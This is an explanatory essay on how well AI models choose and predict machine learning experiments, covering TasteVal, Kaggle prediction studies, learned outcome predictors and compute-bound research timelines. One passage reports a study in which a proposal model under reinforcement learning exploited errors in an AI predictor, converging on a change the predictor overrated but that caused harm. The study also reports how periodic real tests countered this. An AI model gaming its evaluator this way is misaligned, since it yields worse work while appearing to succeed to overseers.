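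Choosing between two published methods leaves out the ideas that never became papers. Including them requires someone to carry out ideas regardless of how promising they look. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang paid 43 researchers to do this. Each researcher received a randomly assigned idea for a new way of prompting language models, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours each building the method, running the experiments and writing a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

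Before anyone tried these ideas, reviewers had rated the AI system's ideas 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. After execution, the AI system's ideas scored 4.1 and the human ideas still scored 4.8. With 24 ideas from the AI system and 19 from people, the final difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the difference in how much their scores changed is too large to be due to chance.

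The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the study is poor evidence about the ideas of current models but better evidence about the reviewers. Individual ideas' scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated on most measures, and the AI system's ideas that were rated more exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. The reviewers' comments help explain this. Before execution, reviewers tended to assume that the method would work and judge how interesting that would be. One wrote that an idea's success was "pretty hard to predict" and that its value depended entirely on the experiments. After execution, reviewers could see whether the method had beaten a simple alternative, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs that hardly anyone had raised earlier.

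AI agents could now do much of the work that took each of these researchers 103 hours. Prompting methods need no training runs, so having agents try every idea may be a good substitute for predicting which one will work. It is a much weaker substitute when each attempt requires training a model.

### Predicting how much an idea will help

Researchers need to know how much an idea will help as well as which idea will work best, because a small improvement may not justify the GPU-hours. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues asked language models to predict the size of each effect, using eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. The tasks included flagging toxic comments, identifying dog breeds from photographs and estimating New York taxi fares.

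For each task, Bansal and colleagues started with a program that would have placed near the middle of the contest's leaderboard. An AI model proposed four changes to it, then two further changes to each of the four resulting programs, and carried out all twelve. Three models did this for eight tasks, giving 288 ideas. Bansal and colleagues then removed failed runs and unusable answers, which left 269.

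The models were asked for ideas, half of which should improve the score and half of which should worsen it while still looking like something a competent researcher might propose. When trying to improve the score, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62%, and Kimi K3, a model whose parameters are public, 52%. Between 15% and 27% of the ideas meant to worsen the score improved it.

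Five models then predicted the score after each change. They saw the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the exact code changes. To compare tasks, Bansal and colleagues measured score changes in standard deviations, so a change of 1 equaled the typical spread of outcomes on that task. Their main measure was R², the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common, which is 1 if predictions track outcomes perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

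| Model | R² | Slope | Right direction | Share of best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 70% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 36% |

The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, accounted for about half of the variation and got the direction right for 82% of ideas. Always guessing "worse" would have been right little more than half the time. Many of the errors were on ideas with almost no effect, where the direction may have depended on which examples happened to be in the test data. Other errors were large. In the dog breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed constraining an initial classifier ten times more strongly and predicted that this would lower the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a fall, of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.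 The classifier was only the starting point for further training, so its quality was a poor guide to the final result.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments but 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on a task with tabular data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. A researcher with a new task therefore can't tell from the average how far to trust a model's prediction. The competitions are also old and public, so the models may have read about what worked in some of them, which would make their predictions more accurate than on a new problem.

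Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated large changes. The slope in the table shows how much the predictions rose when the actual change rose by 1. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2. Any sensible forecaster shows this pattern, because someone unsure whether an idea will succeed or fail should predict something in between. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49, lower than Opus 5.5's 0.61. Dividing R² by the slope gives the slope in the other direction, from prediction to outcome, which is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8. So when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8. People who use these predictions to plan experiments should shrink them slightly, though the largest successes will still exceed the predictions.

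More reasoning improved the predictions of the three strongest models. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest, so some results that seem unpredictable at first can be predicted with more thought. The results depended little on which model wrote the code. When two models implemented the same 66 ideas, the results for 58 of them differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The models also showed no tendency to favor their own ideas.

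### What an imperfect prediction is worth

Suppose a researcher has n ideas and enough compute to test one. They ask a model to predict all the outcomes and test the idea it ranks highest. Bansal and colleagues show that, if predictions and outcomes follow a bell-shaped distribution,

expected gain of the chosen idea = √R² × expected gain of the best idea,

with both gains measured from the average idea.

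We can see why by measuring predictions and outcomes in their own standard deviations. The correlation between them is √R², so ideas with predictions z above the mean have outcomes that average √R² × z above the mean. On average, the highest of n predictions is some distance m above the mean prediction, and the best of n outcomes is the same distance above the mean outcome, because both follow the same type of distribution. Choosing the idea with the highest prediction therefore yields √R² × m on average, while a perfect choice would yield m.

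For Opus 5.5, √0.49 is 0.7. With ten ideas, m is about 1.54, so the best idea lies about 1.54 standard deviations above average and the chosen one about 1.08. If each test takes 1,152 GPU-hours, as in the earlier comparison of sorted and shuffled texts, testing all ten ideas would find the best one but take 11,520 GPU-hours. Testing only the chosen idea takes a tenth of that and gives the researcher 70% of the benefit.

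If ideas take little effort to generate, the researcher can also ask for a hundred. The best of a hundred lies about 2.51 standard deviations above average, and the one Opus 5.5 would choose lies about 1.76 above, which is still higher than the best of ten. Generating more ideas can therefore make up for mediocre judgment, provided the extra ninety are as varied and as good on average as the first ten. They may not be, because a model asked for a hundred ideas could start repeating itself.

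The 70% is probably optimistic for real research. Half of the ideas in the study came from a request to make things worse, which spread the outcomes more widely than a normal list of ideas meant to help would, and so made them easier to predict. If the errors stayed the same size but the variance of the outcomes halved, R² would fall from 0.49 to about 0.32, and the chosen idea would yield 57% of the best one's gain. The bell-shaped distribution is also doubtful, since most ideas in the study had very little effect and a few had a large one. An average idea can easily be harmful, so even an idea well above average may not improve the current program.

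### Error that no predictor can remove

An R² of 0.49 leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and it matters how much of that is due to chance rather than ignorance. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so they could not tell how well a perfect predictor would have done. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimated the part due to chance. TasteVal mainly tests how efficiently AI models and human experts direct a series of experiments, but it also produced a large record of experiments with known scores.

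Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from this record, drawn from 120 research runs on four tasks. They gave a model descriptions of the task and the next experiment, along with the run's earlier experiments and their scores, and the model predicted the next score. The error was the distance between the predicted and real scores, divided by the typical change in score between consecutive experiments earlier in that run. An error of 1 means the prediction missed by as much as the score usually changes. Jaffe and Sherburn capped each error at 2 so that a few very large errors would not dominate the average.

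Predicting that the next score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting that it will equal the best score so far gives 0.561. A model that does no better than these simple rules has learned nothing useful from the description of the experiment.

Random variation between runs sets a floor on prediction error. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 of the experiments nine times each with new random seeds to measure how much the scores varied. They calculated that a perfect predictor, given the true average score of every experiment but not the random variation in a particular run, would still have an error of 0.211. The real floor is somewhat higher, because the agent that writes the code can also implement the same description in slightly different ways, which the reruns did not capture.

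Models have closed about half of the gap between the last-score rule's error and the floor, or about 43% of the gap measured from the better of the two simple rules. Their error is near 0.41. At least 0.21 of that would remain with any predictor, so better models could remove at most 0.20.

Not all of that 0.20 is a shortage of skill. The oracle knows each experiment's true average, which one would learn by running it many times. A perfect researcher would have to predict without those runs, so would score somewhere between today's models and the oracle, though nobody knows where. If such a researcher could reach only 0.35, most of the gap would consist of facts that people can discover only by experiment.

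The trend so far shows only that the models haven't reached that point. Their error has fallen by about 0.05 per year since GPT-4 Turbo. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted an S-shaped curve and extrapolated that models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030, give or take about a year. But they fixed the lower end of the curve at the noise floor, so they assumed that predictors can eventually learn everything except the noise, which the data can't yet confirm.

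The noise hinders research less than the floor may suggest, because the floor only limits forecasts of a single measurement. A researcher who wants to know whether sorted texts help cares about the average effect, which extra runs can estimate as precisely as the budget allows. The models' prediction error above the floor is what leads people to spend compute on the wrong ideas.

### Predictors that learn from past runs

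The models in these two studies relied mostly on general knowledge and any earlier results they were shown. A company that has run thousands of experiments could also train a predictor on its own records. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained one on about 497,000 logged runs of programs that AI agents had written for 17 Kaggle tasks. The model has only 4 billion parameters. It reads a program and a description of the data, and predicts everything the program would print, including error messages and the final score.

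On new programs for the same tasks, the small model's prediction matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the larger general models tested. The small model predicted the score to within 5% in 78.1% of cases, though copying the score of the most similar program in the records came that close in 55.6%. On three tasks absent from the training data, its match with real output fell to 53.3%, against 42.1% for the best general model, so much of what it had learned was evidently specific to the 17 tasks.

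Much of it also concerned bugs. Just over half of the programs in the records had crashed. The model was best at predicting errors that are visible in the code, such as faulty syntax, and worst at predicting which programs would run out of time. Predicting crashes is useful, but they are an accidental difficulty, and an agent that wrote better code would need the warning less.

The predictions still helped an agent choose among four candidate programs at each step. With the best selection rule, the agent reached an average leaderboard percentile of 52.1, up from 45.4 without predictions. Ko and colleagues also had the model report its confidence, and skipped most of the runs whose outcome it predicted with high confidence. This saved 30% to 40% of the time spent running programs and left the results about as good.

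Similar methods help with language models, whose training runs take far more compute. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected over 2,600 records of experiments that had used more than 171,000 GPU-hours, about 66 each. Knowledge from past results in the same setting raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27. When an agent could test only a fixed number of ideas, this knowledge increased the best improvement it found by 15.8%. Knowledge from other settings increased that improvement by 11.6%, which is encouraging because a new project has no records of its own. Adding such knowledge could help more than switching models or letting the model reason for longer.

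Researchers can also use a predictor to train a model to propose better ideas. The direct method would be reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many proposals and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, calculate that a typical setup would need 25,600 proposals. Testing them all at 45 GPU-hours each would take 1,152,000 GPU-hours. They replaced almost all of these tests with predictions from GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which could refer to the results of 100 real experiments.

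Training rewards any proposal the predictor rates highly, even when the rating is wrong. At first, GPT-6 Sol ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time. As training went on with the same 100 records, this fell to 37%, worse than chance. The model making the proposals had moved toward ideas that the predictor overrated. For example, the predictor predicted that one change to a training method would help, but it did considerable harm. By the middle of training, 79% of the proposals for the affected family of models used that change.

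Lin and colleagues dealt with this by pausing three times to run some of the predictor's highest-rated proposals and add the results to its records. With these updates, the predictor's accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%, and the share of proposals using the harmful change dropped to 8%. When they ran randomly chosen proposals instead, the final improvement was more than a third smaller, presumably because those proposals often missed the errors that training was about to exploit.

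The trained model had only 27 billion parameters, but on tasks it had not seen, its proposals brought more than twice the average improvement of GPT-6 Sol's. For conventional language models, 39% of its proposals still made things worse, down from 70% before training. When GPT-6 Sol could consult 300 past results, only 30% of its proposals made things worse, but its average improvement was much smaller because it rarely proposed anything that helped a lot. The new approach used 200 real experiments in total. Later in training, 69 of them were enough to keep the predictions useful for more than 14,000 proposals.

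## Choosing the next experiment on a fixed compute budget

A good prediction helps a researcher pick one idea from a list, but a project requires many such choices, and each result changes what is worth trying next. Suppose the researcher with the sorted texts has 5,000 GPU-hours for the whole project. The first comparison used 1,152 of them and gave an average loss of 3.02 for easy-first order and 3.05 for shuffled text. The remaining hours are enough for about 20 more runs.

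How much the researcher learns from those 20 runs depends on experimental taste, the part of research taste that applies once the problem is fixed. It covers which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. *TastyBench* describes research taste as a multiplier on compute, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same GPU-hours.

### Experiments that can change the next decision

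The researcher can think of two explanations for the lower loss. Models may learn better when easy texts come first, or sorting may help only because it puts similar texts next to each other, in which case any other way of grouping similar texts should work too. The researcher should look for a better way to score difficulty if the first explanation is right, and sort by topic instead if the second is. The researcher thinks the two are equally likely and has two experiments in mind, each with three runs.

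| Experiment | GPU-hours | Loss if easy texts should come first | Loss if grouping is what helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three more runs, easiest first | 576 | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| Three runs, hardest first | 576 | 3.05 or higher | 3.02 |

Both explanations predict the same loss for the easiest-first runs, so only the hardest-first runs can distinguish between them. Suppose that, given seed noise, the hardest-first runs point to the correct explanation 90% of the time, and that the follow-up project will take 3,000 GPU-hours. Without more evidence, the researcher chooses the wrong explanation half the time and wastes 1,500 GPU-hours on average. The hardest-first runs use 576 GPU-hours and reduce the average waste to 300, a saving of 1,200.

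The same experiment would be a poor choice before a small follow-up. It takes 576 GPU-hours and lowers the chance of a mistake by 40 percentage points, so it saves compute on average only if the follow-up takes more than 576/0.4 = 1,440 GPU-hours. For a smaller follow-up, the researcher should pick an explanation and try it. Because an experiment's value depends on which doubt is holding up the next decision, repeating the easiest-first runs becomes the better experiment if the main doubt is whether the gap between 3.02 and 3.05 is due to chance.

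### Stopping early and changing one thing at a time

Researchers also save compute by stopping runs that are going badly. Running ten ideas once each takes 1,920 GPU-hours. Pausing every run a quarter of the way through and finishing only the best two takes 10 × 48 + 2 × 144 = 768 GPU-hours. But some good ideas look bad early. Under the sorting idea, a model that has seen only easy texts by the quarter mark will probably do poorly on ordinary text, even if it would have finished ahead. This rule could therefore reject the sorting idea every time, so someone still has to judge which ideas deserve longer runs.

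The usual advice is to change one thing at a time, which makes more sense when the runs follow one another and each result can redirect the next. If a single run combines a new order, a new definition of "easy" and larger adjustments, and the loss falls, the researcher doesn't know which change to keep. A set of runs planned together can separate the effects of combined changes. With three changes and eight runs, a researcher could give two runs each to the original design and to each change, so that every estimate compares two runs with two. Running all eight combinations once would instead compare the four runs that include a change with the four that don't, which halves the variance of each estimate and also reveals interactions between the changes.

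### What better choices are worth to an agent

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, measured how much an AI agent gains from choosing more carefully what to run. The agent had 24 hours on one GPU for each of 20 machine learning tasks taken from published papers. Normally, the agent writes one modified program, runs it, and builds on the best program so far. Foster and colleagues instead had it write 15 candidates at each step, and a language model used a knockout tournament to choose which one to run. The same 27-billion-parameter model wrote and judged the candidates.

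Scores were scaled so that 0 is the worst score any agent had reached and 1 is the best published result. The average rose from 0.684 with random choice to 0.711 when the judge chose by reasoning alone. In a second version, the judge could run five-minute pilot experiments before most choices. The pilots used GPU time and slowed early progress, but the final average was 0.729. Always running the candidate with the best validation score would have given 0.748, so reasoning alone captured about 42% of the available gain, and reasoning with pilots about 70%. Both gains are modest. On a randomly chosen task, a run with either version beat a run without it about 59% of the time, which is only just distinguishable from chance.

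The time saved looks larger than the gain in score. The two versions ended only 4% higher, but they reached the old final score after about 15 hours instead of 24, more than a third sooner. Agents improve slowly late in a run, so a small gain at that stage can take many hours.

Foster and colleagues also tested their judges on pairs of programs from earlier runs, asking which would lead to the better result. Three leading models that only read the programs were right 65% to 67% of the time. A judge with five minutes of pilot experiments was right 78.5% of the time, rising to 82.8% with 30 minutes and 84.0% with four hours. Even short experiments gave the judge a lot of information that it couldn't get from reading the code, but 48 times as much running time added only 5.5 percentage points.

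### How TasteVal isolates judgment

When an agent writes its own programs, poor results can come from poor code or poor judgment. In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn published TasteVal, which is designed to separate the two. The participant, a person or an AI model, describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent writes all the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The coding agent is always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether a person or a model is giving the instructions. Another model rejects any description so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions itself.

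Each attempt has a budget of 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 GPU and must finish within 120 hours of starting. The participant runs one experiment at a time, so this is serial compute, meaning computing time on runs that must happen in sequence because each depends on the last result. Time spent thinking between experiments doesn't count against the 40 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can learn them in training. The tasks range from choosing training data to making models resist hostile prompts. They published one example task that is not part of the test. The participant gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must use it to build an ordered training set of 500 million tokens for a small model. The score is the model's average loss across the languages. There are 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu,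 but both languages count equally, so the participant has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu. After each experiment the participant sees a score on one set of texts, but the final score is on a hidden set.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This baseline is demanding because it compares the best of about three people with a model's average over six attempts.

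The main measure is the compute multiplier, the compute the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needs to reach it. Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn use the lower of the two final scores. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a final score that the model passed after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model took all 40 hours to reach a lower final score that the expert passed after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. They also report a performance multiplier, the model's final score on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

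### What the models and the experts did

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released since 2023. The table shows some of them.

| Participant | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier | Experiments proposed per attempt | Cancelled per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 23.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25.3 | 0.1 |
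| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22.4 | 1.3 |
| Best expert per task | 1 | 1 | 48.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 | 37.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 84.8 | 0.0 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, most of it salary. Opus 5.5's multiplier doesn't depend much on the size of the budget. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every attempt short at various points from 10 hours onward, it stayed between 2.0 and 2.4.

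The experts followed the textbook habits more closely than the models that beat them. They proposed about twice as many experiments, usually with a single change in each, and cancelled 11% of them. Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment and cancelled fewer than 3%, typically because of a bug rather than a failing idea. It also rarely repeated a run with a new seed. The leading models probably made up for this with better starting points, since they can draw on far more published methods than any one person, but TasteVal doesn't test that explanation.

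Newer models also make better use of the last part of the budget. Older ones such as OpenAI's o1 typically found one working solution and then spent the remaining time tuning its hyperparameters. 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts improved after the thirtieth GPU-hour, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

Working through a coding agent may have put some participants at a disadvantage. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by letting Opus 4.8 write and run its own code on the same tasks, and its multiplier was about the same, 0.80 compared with 0.84 through the agent. But they didn't test any experts this way. The model that screened experiment descriptions rejected 5.6 per expert attempt, mostly for being underspecified, compared with about 0.5 per Opus 5.5 attempt. Rejections used no GPU time and became rarer as the experts went on, but people who are used to working out the details while coding may do somewhat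 better when they write the code themselves.

### Why compute and final scores improve at different rates

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Before that, it doubled every 14.0 months. The performance multiplier has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023.

The two rates can differ this much because of diminishing returns. Imagine an expert whose score rises by 0.15 with each doubling of compute, from 0.70 at 10 hours to 0.85 at 20 and 1 at 40. A model that ends at 0.70 has a compute multiplier of 0.25. A model twice as efficient as the expert reaches 1 at 20 hours and ends at 1.15, with a multiplier of 2. The second model's multiplier is eight times the first's, but its final score is only 64% higher. The curve is invented, but the multipliers and scores of these two imaginary models are close to those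 measured for GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5.

Diminishing returns are not a full explanation, because on this curve the final scores should also have started to rise faster when the compute multiplier did. Jaffe and Sherburn found no significant change in the trend of final scores, although the strongest hint of one came on the same date, December 11, 2025, when GPT-5.2 was released. A moderate acceleration could easily go undetected in data this noisy.

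Flat curves also make the compute multiplier sensitive to small differences in final performance. If neither the expert nor the model improves much after the twentieth hour, a model that ends slightly below the expert gets a multiplier of about 0.5, and one that ends slightly above gets about 2. A model's multiplier often differs between tasks by orders of magnitude, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the figure for any single model. The fast trend covers less than a year and about three doublings, so it is a weak basis for predicting the next three.

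The compute multiplier is the relevant measure for someone who wants results of the present quality sooner. Opus 5.5 leads the best experts by 14% on the final score, which matters more to someone who wants results that no expert could get with the same budget.

### Tasks without a score, and the lack of inventions

Participants in TasteVal learn how well they are doing after every experiment, feedback that researchers rarely get. To see how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which they withheld the scoring function and the validation data. Participants knew that a score existed but not how it was computed.

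Withholding the score roughly halved both models' compute multipliers, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5, though with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The multipliers still compare the models with experts who could see their scores, so the models might look better against experts who couldn't. Both models sensibly built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data resembling what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. Knowing what to measure seems to be part of choosing experiments well, and Opus 5.0 was better at it.

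Jaffe and Sherburn also examined how original the solutions were. They had an AI model with web access search the literature and sort 540 submissions by AI participants into four classes:

- **Tuned:** an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- **Composed:** a new combination of published parts.
- **Modified:** a combination in which at least one part had changed structurally.
- **Invented:** a solution with at least one part that doesn't exist in the literature.

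None of the 540 counted as invented. Neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts, including failed experiments. Tuned solutions were the majority in attempts with a compute multiplier below 0.5, and composed solutions were the majority in attempts above 0.5.

The experts didn't invent any methods either, so the lack of invented methods in the AI systems' submissions doesn't prove that they can't invent them. Of the experts' submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The budget of 40 GPU-hours is about a fifth of one training run in the sorted-text project, and scoring usually takes under ten minutes. Under these conditions, a skilled person combines known methods. The labels do show that the rapid improvement since December has come from choosing and combining known methods well, and it may slow down on problems where known methods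 are not enough.

### More thinking between experiments

While an experiment runs, a model can wait or think. Jaffe and Sherburn varied how much Opus 5.0 thought, and its compute multiplier rose from 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.97 at the medium setting and 1.29 at the highest. They then stopped the model from idling until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. On six of the tasks, this raised its efficiency by a further factor of 1.38 and cost 53% more, but the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so there may have been no gain.

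With the extra thinking, the model often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result and listed in advance what would make it stop a running experiment. It also searched the literature much more widely. It cancelled 3.4 experiments per attempt, up from 1.3, which brought it closer to the experts' habits.

Some choices of experiment may be poor only because nobody thought about them for long enough. A person can't reason carefully for six hours during every six-hour run, but a model can. Where GPU time is scarce and tokens are cheap, a model's reasoning can partly replace compute for experiments.

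### Next steps in real research sessions

TasteVal uses artificial tasks, whereas Anthropic studied decisions its own researchers had made. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher was using Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of the moments it found, the researcher took a detour that delayed the work before getting back on track. Anthropic showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

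Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so these percentages don't show that the models have better judgment than the researchers. Suppose a person and a model each choose a good next step 70% of the time, independently. If we compare them only where the person chose badly, the model will choose well, and so win, 70% of the time, despite being no better. This comparison leaves out the person's good choices, where the model could at best tie.

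Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like, and a footnote gives the result for 127 other moments, in which the researcher's next move was already strong. The models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time in those cases. If that figure applies to Mythos Preview, and a third of a researcher's decisions are detours, the model would improve on 0.64/3 + 0.20 × 2/3, or about 35% of decisions. It would improve on half only if more than two-thirds of the decisions were detours. The researcher wasn't necessarily better the other 65% of the time, since many of the suggestions may have been equally good.

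Some of the researchers' "mistakes" were probably just bad luck, because a sensible step that failed looks like a detour to a judge who knows the outcome. The rise from 51% to 64% is still informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. A model that is right fairly often when a researcher goes wrong is also useful as a second opinion, provided the researcher can tell when to take its advice.

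### Whether experimental taste is essential

Choosing experiments would still be difficult even if writing code took no effort. Every participant in TasteVal had the same coding agent, yet their compute multipliers ranged from about 0.01 to 2.3. Most of that spread reflects skill, since participants with identical tools and budgets needed very different amounts of compute to reach the same score. AI systems are acquiring this skill quickly, at least on tasks that return a reliable score within hours.

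Quick feedback probably helps explain why models do better here than at choosing what to study. A model that picks a poor experiment gets a poor result and can correct course, and a company can train models on the same signal. Research proposals have no such signal, and the best model still trailed human researchers in the test of safety proposals that Anthropic published in August. The TasteVal tasks without a score are closer to that harder problem. Jaffe and Sherburn tried two models on them, and both seemed to do worse than on the scored ones, though four tasks are too few to be sure.

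Even the most skilled researcher still has to run experiments. Foster and colleagues' judges learned more from five minutes of pilot experiments than leading models could work out from the code. With a multiplier of 2.3, a model still needs about 17 GPU-hours to match what the expert did in 40, and doubling the multiplier would only reduce that to almost 9. Better taste in experiments can keep lowering the number, but each experiment still has to finish before its result can guide the next.

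## Waiting for experiments, and why small ones do not replace large ones

Suppose the researcher with the sorted texts needs twelve experiments, and the design of each depends on the result of the one before. Each takes three days of coding and five days of training, so the project takes 12 × (3 + 5) = 96 days. An AI agent that codes ten times faster cuts each experiment to 5.3 days and the project to about 64 days, a speedup of only 1.5 times. Even if coding took no time, training would still take 12 × 5 = 60 days, and the speedup would be only 1.6 times.

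Programmers used to spend much of their wait for the computer waiting for other people's jobs to finish, and time-sharing removed most of the wait. A researcher also has to wait for the experiment itself to run.

### What sets the wait

Each adjustment in a training run builds on the last, so more GPUs can share the work of one adjustment but can't start the next until it is done. If a run makes 50,000 adjustments in five days on eight GPUs, each adjustment takes about 8.6 seconds. If exchanging results between GPUs takes at least half a second per adjustment, no matter how many GPUs are used, the run can't take less than about seven hours.

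Larger batches of text can keep more chips busy, but they may also change the result. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared optimizers, the procedures that use a model's measured error to adjust the model, on 128 chips with batches of at least 400,000 tokens. Another group, working mostly with one to eight GPUs and much smaller batches, ranked the optimizers differently. Wen and colleagues suspect that batch size explains much of the disagreement.

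Researchers also wait for their turn on shared machines. Suppose a cluster runs one job at a time, jobs vary randomly in length around an average of one day, and people submit them at random times. If they submit 0.8 jobs a day, queueing theory gives an average wait of 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 days before a job starts. If AI agents help them submit 0.95 jobs a day, the wait rises to 19 days. Real clusters run many jobs at once, which shortens the wait, but faster coding still lengthens the queue unless somebody buys more machines or rejects some experiments.

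Managing large experiments also takes work. One of the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 kept a big spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each should run, and another had to make sure that faults in the cluster didn't stop runs. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned such tasks. AI agents can take over the spreadsheet and monitor the runs, but the computing still takes just as long.

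### Running experiments side by side

With more GPUs, the researcher can test more variants in each round, but this doesn't reduce the number of rounds. By the earlier figures, testing a hundred ideas instead of ten in a single round takes ten times the compute but raises the gain by only 63%, whereas if the same compute were spread over ten successive rounds, each could build on the last.

Running experiments in parallel makes some searches faster. Suppose a researcher wants the largest of 1,000 possible adjustment sizes at which training remains stable. Testing the middle value and discarding half the range each time takes ten successive five-day runs, or 50 days. Nine runs at once cut the range to a tenth, so the search takes three rounds, or 15 days and 27 runs. With 999 runs at once, it takes five days. Each further gain in speed requires a much larger increase in compute.

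That search works because the researcher can list the runs in advance. When a result determines what to design next, the researcher has to prepare for every possible result to avoid waiting. If each of the twelve experiments has two outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different follow-up, covering every case at once takes 4,095 runs, and only twelve of them are useful.

It is more sensible to look one step ahead. The researcher runs each experiment at the same time as both possible follow-ups, which completes two steps in five days. Training then takes 30 days instead of 60 and uses 18 runs instead of 12. If a model predicts the outcome correctly 80% of the time, the researcher can run only the likelier follow-up, which takes about 35 days and 14 runs. Few people would do this if each follow-up took three days to code, so AI agents make it easier to trade compute for time by writing the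 code faster. But preparing follow-ups in advance fails when the result is one nobody anticipated, such as a bug or a strange loss curve.

### Stopping early and training faster

Stopping runs early saves time and compute, but their loss curves might have crossed later. Wen and colleagues found that the curves of different optimizers may cross several times while the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, falls toward the end of a run, so they recommend comparing only finished runs. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) describes a method called Hyperball that starts slightly worse than the usual one and overtakes it as the learning rate falls, so a researcher who stopped both runs halfway might have rejected it.

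Early stopping seems safer for choosing training data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) found that partly trained models predicted the best data as well as fully trained smaller models that used the same compute.

Better training code can shorten a run without changing the experiment. This can help Muon, an optimizer that updates each grid of parameters in a network as a whole, while the standard optimizer, AdamW, updates every parameter separately. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two on small language and image models. Given the same data, Muon reached a lower loss in all 20 paired tests. Given the same running time, Muon did better on images but AdamW did better on language, because Muon's own calculations took over half of the training time.

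Those tests used a reference version of Muon on a single chip, and Wen and colleagues note that good code can bring the extra time per adjustment below 10%. The language result may therefore reflect the code more than the method. The problem persists at larger sizes, though. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested models with up to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower loss after the same number of adjustments, but AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time.

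AI agents can do the engineering needed to speed up such code. In the twelve-step project, doubling the training speed as well as coding ten times faster would cut the total to about 34 days. But if the GPUs already spend 40% of their time on useful arithmetic, perfect code could make a run at most 2.5 times faster.

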